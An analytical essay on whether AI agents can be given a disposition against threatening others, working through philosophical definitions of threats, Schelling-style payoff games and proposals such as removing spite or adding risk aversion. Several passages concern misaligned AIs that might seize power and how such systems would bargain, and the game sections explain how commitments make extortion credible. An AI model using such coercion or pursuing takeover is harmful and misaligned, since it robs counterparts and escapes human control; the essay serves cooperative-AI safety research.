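# AI agents that will not threaten others: whether the disposition can be built, and what it does to cooperation

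## What is a threat, and what would it mean to be disposed against making one?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It acts for a person or organization, such as a shopper, a firm or a government office, which economists call its principal. When agents with different principals settle a price or share a scarce resource, their goals partly coincide and partly clash, and game theorists call such interactions mixed-motive. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* attributes the present interest in these interactions to two changes. As developers deploy more agents, models that used to deal with a single user increasingly deal with other agents, including other people's. Their interactions have also shifted from mostly cooperative to mixed-motive. Social norms,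 laws and institutions constrain humans who bargain with strangers, but most of the equivalents for AI agents do not yet exist.

An agent can try to get its way with others by threatening them. Some researchers would like to build or select agents that are disposed not to threaten anyone, or at least not to threaten parties that have threatened nobody. To judge this idea, we need to know what such an agent would refrain from doing, and the ordinary use of the word "threat" is little help. People say that a robber threatens murder, a union threatens a strike and a power company threatens disconnection, but it is far from clear that such an agent should avoid all of these.

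### Threats, offers and warnings

Most modern discussion goes back to "Coercion", a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his analysis. P coerces Q into not doing A when P, aiming to keep Q from doing A, tells Q that P will attach a consequence to A that makes doing it less attractive than not doing it, and Q finds this credible and does not do A, partly to avoid the consequence. On this account coercion must succeed, so a threat that Q defies is at most attempted coercion.

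When studying a disposition to threaten, whether an agent attempts threats matters more than whether they succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether a threat works may depend only on the target's mood at the time. An agent that threatens a hundred counterparts and gets nothing from any of them is clearly disposed to threaten, even though it has coerced nobody in Nozick's sense.

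A threat is a conditional statement or commitment that one party will make another, the target, worse off than a baseline unless the target complies. The baseline is how the target would fare if nobody had made the proposal. An offer has the same logical form (P will bring about C if and only if Q does A), but declining it leaves the target no worse off than the baseline. A robber makes a threat because a passerby who keeps her wallet gets hurt, which is worse than a normal walk home. A travel agent selling a holiday package makes an offer because a customer who declines is no worse off than before. A mixed proposal ("help me and I will pay you, refuse and I will hurt you") is a threat because refusing it leaves the target below the baseline.

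Warnings are harder to separate from threats. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) calls a statement a warning if the speaker would have reason to carry out the painful action anyway if the listener went ahead. He counts telling a trespasser that one will call the police as a warning, and telling him that one will shoot as a threat. Nozick's test concerns the speaker's reasons. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), an ethics lecture handout, sets out his cases about an employer who announces before a union vote that the firm will close if the union wins. The announcement is a threat if the employer would rather stay open and commits to closing in order to frighten the voters, or if it is indifferent between closing and staying open and makes the announcement to sway the vote. It is a warning if the employer would prefer to close and says so only to inform the staff. The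 disputed case is the employer who would close anyway but speaks up because the news may change votes. Nozick leaned toward calling this a warning, because the wish to deter explains the announcement but not the closure.

Both tests miss a case that matters for anyone who writes rules for agents. An agent can arrange its affairs so that it will have a reason to do harm, and then truthfully report that it has this reason. Schelling noticed that the report by itself is only a warning, because the agent made the threat earlier, when it arranged to have the reason. A ban on certain kinds of sentence would miss this agent, so the definition above covers commitments as well as statements.

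Finally, a deterrent threat is a threat to retaliate if another party attacks, steals or breaks an agreement. Some deterrent threats are close to warnings. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes the threat to fight if attacked as merely communicating incentives the speaker already has, and if it deters, both sides are better off. Others, such as a threat of massive retaliation for a small encroachment, are threats to do something the speaker would not want to do. Strategists use "deterrence" more widely. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014) divides threats by their purpose into deterrence and compellence, roughly preventing an act and bringing one about. "Do not sell to my rival or I will ruin you" is deterrence in that wide sense, but it is not a deterrent threat in the narrow sense because the target had every right to sell. A threat does not have to be wrong. *Coercion*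 (Kiener) gives the example of a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot".

### The trouble with baselines

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline it is compared with. Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events, but he also gave a case that complicates this description. An owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if and only if the slave does A. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, since refusal brings only the usual beating, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Kiener calls these two standards the statistical and the moral baseline. Nozick proposed using whichever one the recipient prefers when they diverge, which correctly classifies the owner's proposal as a threat, since the slave would prefer not to be beaten at all.

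Letting the recipient's preferences decide does not generalise well. Michael Gorr proposed doing so in every case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that customers would prefer free electricity, so a power company would be threatening everyone who has not paid. Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion became the standard treatment, uses a moral baseline. On his account, a proposal is a threat if refusal would leave the recipient worse off than it ought to be, which often means that the proposer would violate its rights. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he held that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue.

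Suppose an agent that sells computing time tells a buyer's agent, "Pay me or I stop supplying you." If the buyer has not paid last month's bill, this is ordinary commerce, because sellers usually cut off non-payers and have a right to do so. If the buyer has paid for the whole year and the seller wants a surcharge in June, the same words are a threat. This is true whether the baseline is what the buyer expects or what it has a right to, because both include the service.

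A harder case lies between these. The seller has supplied the buyer every month at one price, without a contract, and now wants double. This is a threat on the statistical baseline, because refusal leaves the buyer worse off than it expected to be, but an offer on the moral baseline, because the seller owes the buyer nothing. Nozick's tie-break favours the buyer, who prefers the old price, so the demand counts as a threat. In one of his own examples, a regular drug supplier who suddenly refuses to sell unless the customer beats somebody up is likewise threatening to withhold the drug, whereas a stranger with the same proposal is making an offer. The handout *Coercion: Nozick* objects that a shop which raises the price of bread has made a bad offer, perhaps an unfair one, but surely not a threat. A companion handout, *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), reports that Harry Frankfurt had made much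 the same point against Nozick, arguing that the merchant's customers are worse off than before but he has only offered them poorer terms.

That seems right for bread, which the customer can buy next door. It is less comfortable where the buyer has nowhere else to go, and it looks wrong where the seller has seen to that. David Zimmerman imagined a destitute islander whose would-be employer offers a pittance while preventing anyone from building boats. For him the proper comparison is with the islander's situation in the absence of that interference, and by that measure the offer is coercive. (One could also say that the coercion lies in stopping the boats and that the job offer merely profits from it. Little hangs on the choice of words.)

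A baseline that works reasonably well for all these cases is the outcome the target would have had, or was entitled to, without the threatener's intervention. Without the slave owner, nobody would beat the slave, so the owner is making a threat. Without the seller, who owes the buyer nothing, the buyer would get no computing time from that source, so the doubled price is a hard offer, unless the seller has driven off its competitors. Blackmail is a threat even when the blackmailer would be within his rights to report the crime, because without him nobody would report it. The entitlement clause covers the prepaid contract and a lifeguard who haggles with a drowning swimmer. It requires a legal or moral judgement, and I doubt any wording could avoid one. Measured rates of threats between AI agents therefore depend in part on which baseline the graders had in mind.

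### Why a threat needs a commitment

Suppose B holds something worth 4 to either party. A demands it, and says that if B refuses, A will do something that costs B 10 and costs A itself 2. The payoffs, measured from where both parties stand before the demand, are these:

| Outcome | A | B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| B hands it over | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| B refuses, A does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B refuses, A carries out the threat | −2 | −10 | −12 |

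We can predict the outcome by reasoning backwards from the last move. Once B has refused, A chooses between losing 2 and losing nothing, and an A that cares only about these payoffs does nothing. B can work this out, so B refuses and A gets nothing from its demand. B would much rather lose 4 than 10, but the threat is not credible, because B has no reason to believe that A will carry it out. Schelling thought the distinctive feature of such threats was that the threatener wants their effect but never wants to carry them out.

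A can, however, commit itself by taking a step that binds it to a later action it would otherwise prefer to avoid. Suppose A deposits 3 with a third party and forfeits the money if it leaves a refusal unpunished. If B refuses, A loses 2 by carrying out the threat and 3 by backing down, so it carries out the threat. A deposit of 1 would be too small, since A would rather lose 1 than 2. Schelling describes making a threat, a promise or a commitment as visibly and irreversibly reducing some of one's own payoffs. The reduction must be visible because if B never hears of the deposit, it refuses and both sides suffer. It must be irreversible because if B can find the third party and pay it to release A, A is no longer committed.

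Besides posting a deposit, a party can commit itself by staking its reputation, as an insurance company does when it sues over small sums because it will face other claimants later. It can also use a representative whose instructions are hard to change and visible to the other side, or one chosen for his temperament. Schelling mentions the use of thugs and sadists to collect extortion money, since nobody doubts that they will do what a calmer employer might shrink from. An AI agent is also a representative. If its principal could show the other side that the agent always punishes refusal, the agent's disposition would solve the commitment problem.

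Even a committed threat can fail. A may have misjudged what B cares about, the message may not get through, or B may have already bound itself to refuse. Let *p* be the probability that B yields. A's expected gain from a committed threat is

4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 2,

which is positive when *p* is above 2/(4 + 2) = 1/3. In general the threat pays when the chance of success exceeds the cost of carrying it out divided by the sum of that cost and the prize. Schelling derives the same condition in a different notation. The 10 that B stands to lose appears nowhere in it. B's loss affects A's decision only by making B more likely to yield, so a purely self-interested A has no reason of its own to keep the harm small.

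A can, however, do better with a smaller threat. Suppose it commits to carrying out the threat with only some probability after a refusal. B still prefers to yield as long as that probability times 10 exceeds 4, so anything just above 40 per cent is enough. A then loses only about 0.8 on average when B refuses, and the threat is worth making once *p* exceeds about 0.8/4.8, or 1/6. (This follows Schelling in assuming that the chance of failure does not depend on the size of the threat, which he calls a somewhat special assumption.) An agent that can make its threats uncertain can therefore gain by threatening targets that are more likely to refuse than an agent that must commit to carrying out its threats with certainty could gain by threatening.

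For the two parties together the sums look different. When B yields, 4 changes hands and nothing is lost. When A carries out the threat, 12 disappears. At *p* = 1/3 A breaks even, while B loses 8 on average and all of that is waste. At *p* = 0.9 A gains 3.4, B loses 4.6, and the waste is only 1.2. How often an agent threatens, whether its threats work and how much better off a group would be without them are thus separate quantities, and they can move in opposite directions. An agent whose threats always succeed destroys nothing in this game, although it robs everyone it meets. (The game leaves out whatever its victims spend on protecting themselves, or stop producing because somebody will take it.)

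The same numbers apply to deterrence. Suppose A is about to take the thing worth 4, and B threatens retaliation that would leave A worse off by 10 and B worse off by 2. Once the theft has happened, B has nothing to gain by retaliating, so B needs a commitment just as A did, and the threat is worth making if the chance that A backs down is above the same threshold of 1/3. Because the arithmetic is the same, only the baseline distinguishes an extortionist from an owner guarding her property, and an aversion that spares deterrent threats has to rely on it.

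### Being able to threaten and tending to

*Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists properties that might predict how AI agents fare with one another, drawn from a 2025 workshop of researchers. One of them is coerciveness, which the paper phrases as a question: "Can the agent effectively use coercion or threats of harm?" The paper groups coerciveness with credibility, persuasiveness and deception, under communication and commitment. It places spite (valuing the frustration of another's preferences for its own sake) among the agent's basic motives. The Cooperative AI Foundation does not claim that any of the properties is good or bad in itself.

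The question as worded concerns a capability, whereas an agent's disposition, or propensity, is whether it tends to use coercion when it could. In the game, A has the capability if it can find the action that lowers B's payoff by 10, commit to it and make B understand. We learn A's disposition from what it does when it can do all of this and expects B to yield nine times in ten. An agent that never threatens because the idea does not occur to it may look just like one that chooses not to, and the Cooperative AI Foundation warns against being reassured by cooperation that results from strategic incompetence. A low count of threats is evidence about the disposition only where a threat was possible and would have benefited the agent.

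The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, gives vengefulness and spite as examples of propensities and notes that a readiness to punish can help or harm cooperation depending on the context. It also stresses the problem of exploitability. An agent that cooperates unconditionally is unlikely to be deployed in most real settings, so a useful disposition has to hold up against agents that would exploit it.

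Two agents may refrain from threats equally often for different reasons. One reason is that the agent values not making threats, so making one lowers its payoff whatever happens next. If the aversion lowers the payoff by 1, the gain from threatening falls to 6*p* − 3 and the threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If it lowers the payoff by 4 or more, no threat in this game is worth making. But large enough stakes can outweigh an aversion of fixed size. If the prize and the loss from punishment are both ten times as large and the aversion stays at 1, the threshold drops back to 0.35. What the agent is averse to also matters. An agent that minds inflicting harm but not announcing it will bluff, and a bluff that the target believes is as coercive as a real threat.

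A written rule ("never threaten") doesn't have this problem, since it forbids threats whatever the stakes, but it depends on its wording. A rule against hostile conditional sentences would wrongly forbid the power company's reminder and still let an agent threaten by quietly posting a bond. An agent with a trained habit has no written rule to consult. It has learned to avoid whatever resembled a threat during training, so the habit may fail when a new situation looks different, as when agents exchange binding contracts in code and nobody says anything unpleasant.

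An agent may also abstain from threats because it expects to be punished for making them. The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes this instrumental compliance from compliance that involves no such calculation. Agents of the two kinds may behave identically while the penalties hold, but only the second kind still has a reason to abstain when its counterpart cannot complain to anyone.

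## Which dispositions have been proposed, and where does each draw the line?

Most proposals for making AI agents safer to bargain with would change what an agent wants, which affects its threats only indirectly. We can compare them in the game from the previous section. The prize is worth 4, and punishing a refusal lowers B's payoff by 10 and A's by 2, so a self-interested A gains by threatening when the chance *p* that B yields is above 1/3.

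### Changing what the agent wants

In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden asked which dispositions humans should prefer in AI systems that they have failed to align and that might seize power. His early list of candidates includes the absence of spite, diminishing returns to resources, "porous" values and a decision theory that favours cooperation. Such a system could have to deal with parties of comparable strength, such as humans who can still fight back, other misaligned AIs, or aliens. Finnveden wants these dealings to leave the other side better off by its own standards, ideally without the AI giving up much.

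Spite has the most direct connection with threats. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful even if it values frustrating others only under some conditions. They hope that reducing spite would make catastrophic conflict less likely even if developers fail to align their systems. Suppose A counts every unit that B loses as a gain of *s* to itself. A then gets 4 + 4*s* if B yields and −2 + 10*s* if A has to carry out the threat, so the threat pays once *p* exceeds

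(2 − 10*s*)/(6 − 6*s*).

The threshold is 1/3 at *s* = 0 and about 0.19 at *s* = 0.1. Above *s* = 0.2, A would rather hurt B than leave it alone, so it needs no deposit to make its threat credible. But B then expects A to hurt it whether or not it yields, so it has no reason to yield. A vengeful agent, which is spiteful only toward those who refuse, is a more effective extortionist. Removing either kind of spite only returns the threshold to 1/3, and an agent without spite will still extort whenever it expects to profit.

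An agent has diminishing returns to resources if each further unit is worth less to it than the last. A loss then hurts it more than an equal gain helps, so it is more reluctant to make a threat that may fail. Suppose A owns 400 units and values its holdings at their square root. With the original stakes, the probability of B yielding above which A gains by threatening hardly changes, from 0.333 to 0.334. If A stands to win 400 or lose 200, this threshold rises to 0.414. But if A expects B to yield nine times in ten, it will threaten in both cases. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training a closely related trait, partly because it is a broad target and easy to reward accurately. The main benefit it claims is that humans could often pay risk-averse AIs not to rebel, which concerns deals rather than threats.

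*AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* (Chi, 2024) discusses porous values, mostly under the name of low "fussiness". A fussy agent is, roughly, one whose preferences are hard to satisfy. Chi points out a conflict within the concept. An AI that cares only about itself and its immediate surroundings gives distant parties little to attack, but also little to offer in trade. Both features affect how others treat the agent. They affect its own threats mainly because an agent that can get most of what it wants by trading has less to gain from force.

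Finnveden's remaining candidate concerns the agent's decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its act will cause. Under evidential decision theory, it also considers what the act indicates about other agents that reason as it does, and Finnveden thinks this might make cooperation with distant agents rational. It is unclear whether such an agent would also refrain from threatening a nearby target that reasons quite differently.

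In Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?*, Mia Taylor proposes dispositions that would make an AI that has taken over less likely to enter conflicts that could escalate to threats. They include a preference for cooperation, risk aversion, insensitivity to scale, and an absence of spite, fussiness and rigid preferences for particular kinds of fair outcome. An agent that will accept only an equal split, for example, has a reason to fight over 55–45. Taylor sees a tension in these recommendations, because an AI that did end up in charge should probably care about scale and not be risk-averse.

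None of these lists includes an aversion to making threats. Chi does recommend selecting against spite, which removes one motive for threatening. Chi also recommends giving AIs surrogate goals, which are added goals meant to draw other agents' threats away from what the AI originally values, and so limit the damage those threats do.

### Blanket and targeted aversion

An agent with an aversion to threatening is disposed against the act itself, whatever its goals. The aversion can be blanket, covering threats against anyone, whatever they have done, or targeted, covering only threats against parties that have not themselves threatened or attacked.

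*Research priorities for preventing threats*, a research agenda on Tobias Baumann's website about risks of extreme suffering, makes a distinction similar to the targeted version's, separating extortion from retaliatory threats. Where it discusses how to deter threats and make society disapprove of them, it puts "illegitimate" in brackets before "threats". It also suggests that the law is plausibly the most important thing preventing extortion today. A legal line would differ somewhat from that of a targeted aversion, which depends on what the target has done.

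A blanket aversion spares the agent from having to work out who started a quarrel, but leaves it less able to defend itself against exploiters. The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of properties that matter for interactions between agents includes whether an agent penalizes those who exploit it and whether it upholds norms by sanctioning others. A blanket aversion would make an agent less likely to do either, which is the main reason for preferring a targeted one.

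The targeted version is harder to state than it looks, because deterrent threats such as "If you steal from me, I will retaliate" are usually made to parties that have not stolen anything. If the aversion protects everyone with a clean record, the agent can't use such a threat to deter a first offence. To do so, the agent has to consider what would trigger the penalty as well as the target's past. On that reading, it may threaten a penalty that falls only on a party that attacks or threatens.

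The following table applies both aversions to six cases, using the baseline from the previous section.

| Case | Is it a threat? | Blanket aversion | Targeted aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay what you owe or we sue" | Yes, since nobody else would sue | Opposed | Allowed if failing to pay counts as an attack |
| Workers will strike unless pay rises | No, unless they have promised to keep working | Allowed if not a threat | Allowed if not a threat |
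| Sanction for breach of contract | No if it only withholds what is no longer owed, yes if it imposes a penalty | Opposed to the penalty | Penalty allowed if a breach counts as an attack |
| Supplier without a contract doubles its price | No, unless it has driven off its competitors | Allowed if not a threat | Allowed if not a threat |
| "Return what you stole or I will retaliate" | Yes | Opposed | Allowed |
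| "Stand down or I will strike first", said to a suspected aggressor | Yes | Opposed | Depends on the evidence |

Both aversions allow the strike and the supplier's ultimatum, because in each case one side withholds something it does not owe. An agent with either aversion can therefore still bargain very hard.

A blanket aversion to making threats would stop agents from threatening lawsuits, which most people want them to be able to do. A creditor's agent could not even mention the courts. Worse, because the aversion covers only conditional statements and commitments, the agent could still write off the debt or sue without notice, although both parties would usually prefer a letter first. Similarly, an agent that may not threaten a thief might retaliate without warning. A sensible blanket aversion has to cover the harm as well as the threat, or make an exception for courts and arbitrators.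 That exception must require good faith, because a large firm can frighten a small rival with a claim it knows to be baseless.

A targeted aversion is hard to specify because it depends on what counts as an "attack". A debtor who fails to pay has attacked nobody in the ordinary sense, but an agent that cannot threaten any consequence for broken agreements will have trouble getting others to keep them. Counting every breach as an attack would solve this, but late deliveries and ambiguous invoices are common, and each would leave some counterpart open to threats. Parties to a contract can avoid much of this by agreeing on the penalties in advance. A late payer then faces only the penalty it accepted when it signed, and even a blanket aversion could reasonably make an exception for threatening that penalty.

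In the theft case, the targeted aversion needs limits on the size of the threat and on how long the offence counts. As worded, it no longer protects a thief who takes something worth 4, so the victim could demand 40, or threaten the thief again next year over something unrelated. If the thief believes the threat, an expected penalty just above 4, on top of returning the goods, is enough to make such a theft unprofitable, and anything much larger needs some other justification. The definition must also specify whether only the victim may threaten the thief or whether any agent may do so on the victim's behalf. Allowing everyone to do so makes norms easier to enforce, but it also means that one false accusation can expose an agent to threats from any other agent.

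In the last case, nobody has attacked yet. Suppose one counterpart in a hundred is preparing an attack, and the agent's warning system detects 95 per cent of these but also flags 5 per cent of the innocent. Of 10,000 counterparts, the system correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495, so about five in six of the suspects are harmless. An agent that threatens every suspect would mostly threaten harmless parties, whom its aversion to making threats is meant to protect. If it waits for proof, the attack may succeed first. Whether it should threaten on suspicion depends on how common aggressors are and how much damage a first strike does, so no wording of the disposition settles the question.

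### When each side thinks the other began

Two agents with targeted aversions can threaten each other without either acting against its disposition. Suppose X and Y share a computing cluster. X believes their agreement reserves the machines for it at night, while Y believes anyone may use them. X announces that it will cancel any job Y runs after midnight, intending to deter a breach of the agreement. Y believes it has done nothing wrong, so it considers itself free to threaten to cut off X's storage if X cancels anything. X thinks it was only defending its right to the machines, so it regards Y's reply as the first aggressive threat.

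A complete record of the messages would not help, because the agents agree on what happened but disagree about who was entitled to the machines. Taylor's warning about rigid fairness applies here. An agent with fixed and demanding ideas about its fair share will see normal bargaining as an attack, and a targeted aversion restrains it less the more wronged it feels.

Misreading a harmless message can start the same quarrel. If each harmless message independently has a 1 per cent chance of looking like a threat to its recipient, the chance of at least one such mistake in 100 messages is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. These errors do little harm under a blanket aversion, because an agent that wrongly believes itself threatened still does not threaten back. Under a targeted aversion, the mistaken agent may reply with a real threat, which then removes the other agent's restraint too.

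MacAskill and Davidson (2026) describe a larger version of this problem in *The importance of AI character*. Country A is six months ahead of country B in AI, and nobody knows what A's systems would do if A's government ordered them to depose B's leaders. B threatens to attack A's data centres. This is the first explicit threat, but B's leaders regard A's lead as a threat to their country's existence and believe they are deterring an aggressor. MacAskill and Davidson also describe a better outcome, in which both countries' systems operate under a jointly negotiated and verified constitution, and B knows that A's systems will not help to depose its government. This remedy settles in advance what counts as aggression, which a disposition inside one agent cannot do alone.

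Without a treaty, a targeted agent could still ask for clarification before acting, keep its response no larger than the supposed offence, and treat unclear cases as innocent. These measures make escalation less likely, but they also give a real aggressor time to dispute every accusation while it keeps what it took.

### A price on threats or a prohibition

An internal cost of 4 stops every threat in the basic game, but larger stakes can outweigh a fixed cost, as the previous section showed. If all the external stakes grow by a factor of *k* while the internal cost stays at *c*, threatening pays only when

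*p* > 1/3 + *c*/(6*k*).

With *c* = 4 and *k* = 100, the threshold is 0.34. To stop every threat, the internal penalty would have to grow with the prize.

Concern for the target does grow in this way. If A counts B's losses at half the weight of its own, it loses 2 + 5 when it has to carry out the threat and gains 4 − 2 when B yields, so it gains by threatening only if *p* is above 7/9. Multiplying all the payoffs by 100 leaves that threshold the same. If A gives B's losses full weight, it never gains by threatening in this game. The next table gives the chance of success above which each agent gains by threatening.

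| Agent | Basic stakes | Stakes × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Purely self-interested | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Internal cost of 4 per threat | 1 (no threat pays) | 0.340 |
| Owns 400 units, square-root returns | 0.334 | 0.414 |
| Counts B's losses at half weight | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| Follows a rule against threats | Never threatens | Never threatens |

A fixed aversion to making threats works best when the stakes are small, and diminishing returns help only when the stakes are large, so the two would complement each other. But an agent with both would still make threats whenever pursuing a large gain seemed to carry little risk.

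MacAskill and Davidson count an AI that rigidly follows fixed rules as having a character, so a rule against threats can be a full disposition. Such a rule holds whatever the stakes, even when most people would want an exception, for example when a modest threat would stop a mass poisoning. An agent that instead weighs a penalty for threatening against what it has at stake would make that threat. But it would just as readily make one to extort an equally large prize, because who is in the right doesn't affect the comparison.

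Rules also have practical advantages. A model spec is the document in which a developer describes how its model should behave, and Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* recommends qualities that make a model predictable to ordinary users and that outsiders can check. It gives bright-line rules as a straightforward example of predictability. One suggested test is whether two people who read the same rule would agree on which behaviour complies. Blanket aversion does better on this test than targeted aversion, because a grader needs a baseline to judge either one, but for targeted aversion also needs the history of the dispute and a view on who was in the right.

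The same checklist also covers what happens if training only nearly succeeds. Training that narrowly misses blanket aversion may produce an agent too timid to send a reminder about an unpaid bill. If the target is targeted aversion, a near miss could produce an agent that sees aggressors everywhere and feels entitled to punish them, which is close to the vengefulness that Macé and colleagues want to avoid. This seems to me a serious argument for the blanket version, at least for agents whose owners can go to court instead.

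Forethought, however, warns that a trait nobody can switch off may make AI agents unsuitable for some useful deployments. Its example is a journalist so intent on doing good that he cannot report neutrally on a dispute between activists and a company. An agent representing a creditor or theft victim would be similarly limited if it could never mention consequences.

Anthropic also expresses doubts about relying on rules in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). It prefers good judgement combined with a small set of well-understood rules, because it thinks unexplained constraints generalise worse. For example, a model that has learned always to recommend professional help, even where this does not serve the person, might come to see itself as something that cares more about avoiding blame than about the person it is talking to. By the same reasoning, a model that must never threaten even a thief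 caught with the goods might learn that it does not matter much whether people get robbed. This is speculation, but it suggests that training should include the reason for a ban.

Some of the constitution's rules already bear on the six cases. According to Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, Anthropic ranks efforts to benefit society on the model's own initiative below harmlessness, human control, and rules such as those against deception and lawbreaking. A rule against breaking the law would exclude most blackmail and violent intimidation but allow lawful strikes and well-founded lawsuits, which is roughly the line that the word "illegitimate" suggested. It would not exclude legal coercion, such as a rich company's threat to exhaust a small competitor with one arguable lawsuit after another.

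OpenAI gives its models less room for social aims of their own. Forethought reports that OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits the assistant from adopting benefit to society as an independent goal. By default the assistant interprets users as weakly favouring human flourishing, but a user can easily override this. One reason for this restraint, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, is that the company would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale if it trained its models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society.

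The difference matters most when the threat is the principal's idea. Suppose the rich company tells its agent to draft the letter to the competitor. An agent with its own aversion to threats has a reason to refuse or at least object. An agent with no social aims of its own would need a prohibition that covers the letter, and a rule against lawbreaking would not be enough because the letter is legal. The competitor also cannot assume that a developer's published principles apply to the agent it faces. Anthropic says in its constitution that some of its models for specialised uses do not fully fit the document, and a company that wants an agent for hard bargaining may well prefer a specialised one.

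## Does an agent that will not threaten lose out to agents that will?

A company choosing an agent for hard bargaining presumably expects one that will not threaten to get less. When two parties deal only with each other, such an agent could lose out because it forgoes whatever it could have extorted, and because its rival has less to fear and so may take more from it.

In the basic game, a committed threat brings A 6*p* − 2 on average, where *p* is the chance that B yields. By not threatening, A gives up 3.4 if B yields nine times in ten, 1 if B yields half the time, and nothing if *p* is 1/3 or less. An agent that won't threaten therefore gives up the most against counterparts that are easy to frighten.

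### Deterring a thief

The loss of deterrence takes more working out. Suppose a rival can seize something worth 4 from the agent that owns it. Retaliation would not recover the goods, but it would cost the rival 6 and the owner 2. If the rival thinks that the owner will retaliate with probability *q*, it expects to gain

4 − 6*q*

by seizing the goods, which is negative only if *q* is above 2/3. In general, the threshold is the value of the goods divided by the penalty. A limit on the size of retaliation, which a targeted aversion needs for other reasons, therefore makes its likelihood more important. With a penalty of 5 instead of 6, the rival has to think retaliation more than 80 per cent likely.

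The next table shows what a rival that knows the owner well would expect.

| Owner | Chance of retaliation | Rival's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Purely self-interested, no commitment | 0 | +4 |
| Blanket aversion to both threats and harm | 0 | +4 |
| Targeted aversion, no commitment | 0 | +4 |
| Targeted aversion, bound to retaliate | 1 | −2 |

Without a commitment to retaliate, a purely self-interested owner is as exposed as one with a blanket aversion, because it has no reason to retaliate once the goods are gone. The self-interested owner can fix this by making a commitment, but a blanket aversion prevents that. A targeted aversion allows the commitment, though the owner still has to make it.

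An owner with a blanket aversion to making threats, but not to causing harm, can retaliate but can't warn the rival first, which can hurt both sides. Suppose the rival puts the chance of retaliation at 50 per cent without a warning and at 80 per cent after a clear one. Without a warning, it seizes the goods. If the owner then retaliates, the rival ends up 2 worse off and the owner 6 worse off, losses that a clear warning would have prevented.

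A rival is rarely certain whether the owner has a blanket aversion to threats and harm. Let *b* be the probability it assigns to that aversion, and let *r* be the chance that an owner without it would retaliate. The rival's estimate of the chance of retaliation is then *q* = (1 − *b*)*r*. If *r* is 0.9, the owner is safe as long as *b* stays below about 26 per cent. If *r* is only 0.6, the rival seizes the goods whatever the value of *b*. The aversion weakens deterrence only where it lowers *q* from above 2/3 to below it.

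### Carrying out a threat that has failed

An owner that is bound to retaliate will sometimes have to do so when it helps nobody. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent could be disposed to do this, and whether it would be rational to go through with it. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), David Gauthier withdrew a defence of deterrence he had published ten years earlier. He had argued that when an agent expects to do best by adopting an intention to retaliate, it is also rational to retaliate if deterrence fails.

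Gauthier's later argument begins with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would do better by harvesting the two crops together. The farmer whose crop ripens first can return the help only after his own harvest. By then he has nothing left to gain from his neighbour, because he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and will help only if the farmer really means to reciprocate. Gauthier holds that the farmer can sincerely give this assurance and that it is rational to honour it, because he ends up better off than if he had given no assurance.

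Threats usually fail the same test. Suppose two farms share a lane to the public road, and the farmer at the far end proposes to stop helping with its upkeep, since the nearer farmer needs the lane anyway. The nearer farmer threatens to let it decay. If the threat fails and she carries it out, she has no usable lane, which is worse for her than maintaining it alone, as she would have done had she made no threat. Unlike an assurance, which has to be honoured when it has worked, a threat has to be carried out when it has failed. In the theft example, an owner who carries out a failed threat loses 6, compared with 4 for an owner who made no threat.

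Gauthier makes an exception for policies. A firm may rationally take a loss to retaliate against one price cut if its general policy of retaliating leaves it better off. Suppose A threatens 20 counterparts in the basic game and 18 of them yield. A gains 72 and loses 4 by punishing the other two, so the policy leaves it 68 better off, and punishing them passes the test.

The exception does not cover what he calls apocalyptic threats, where the threatener would lose more from one failure than the whole policy could ever gain. Suppose that A loses 100 by punishing a refusal and that each of the 20 counterparts yields with probability 0.99. Each threat is worth about 3 to A on average. But A would lose more by punishing a single refusal than the 80 it could gain if everyone yielded, so it could not rationally carry out the punishment. A knows this in advance, so it could not sincerely make the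 threat either.

Gauthier also suggests that threats might never be rational in a world of fully rational agents, because the rational policy may be to resist them. If so, an agent that will not threaten gives up little when dealing with fully rational agents, but more when dealing with weak or confused ones.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), the philosopher Derek Parfit argues mainly against Gauthier's earlier views. He agrees that a disposition to carry out threats, or to ignore them, can benefit the person who has it, but denies that this makes it rational to act on the disposition. In his example, two people on a desert island can see each other's intentions. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set off a bomb. The other becomes a threat-ignorer, because the only way to stay free is to make such threats pointless.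 Then, in a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller threatens to set off the bomb unless the other hands over a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit thinks that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse the coconut, even if the disposition had saved the person's life before.

David Lewis had made a similar objection to Gauthier about nuclear deterrence. He accepted that it could be rational to intend to retaliate, but not that it would be rational to retaliate. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit answers that the policy requires only the intention or the disposition. He treats any harmful acts that result as unwelcome side effects, which someone who adopts the policy can accept and still call irrational.

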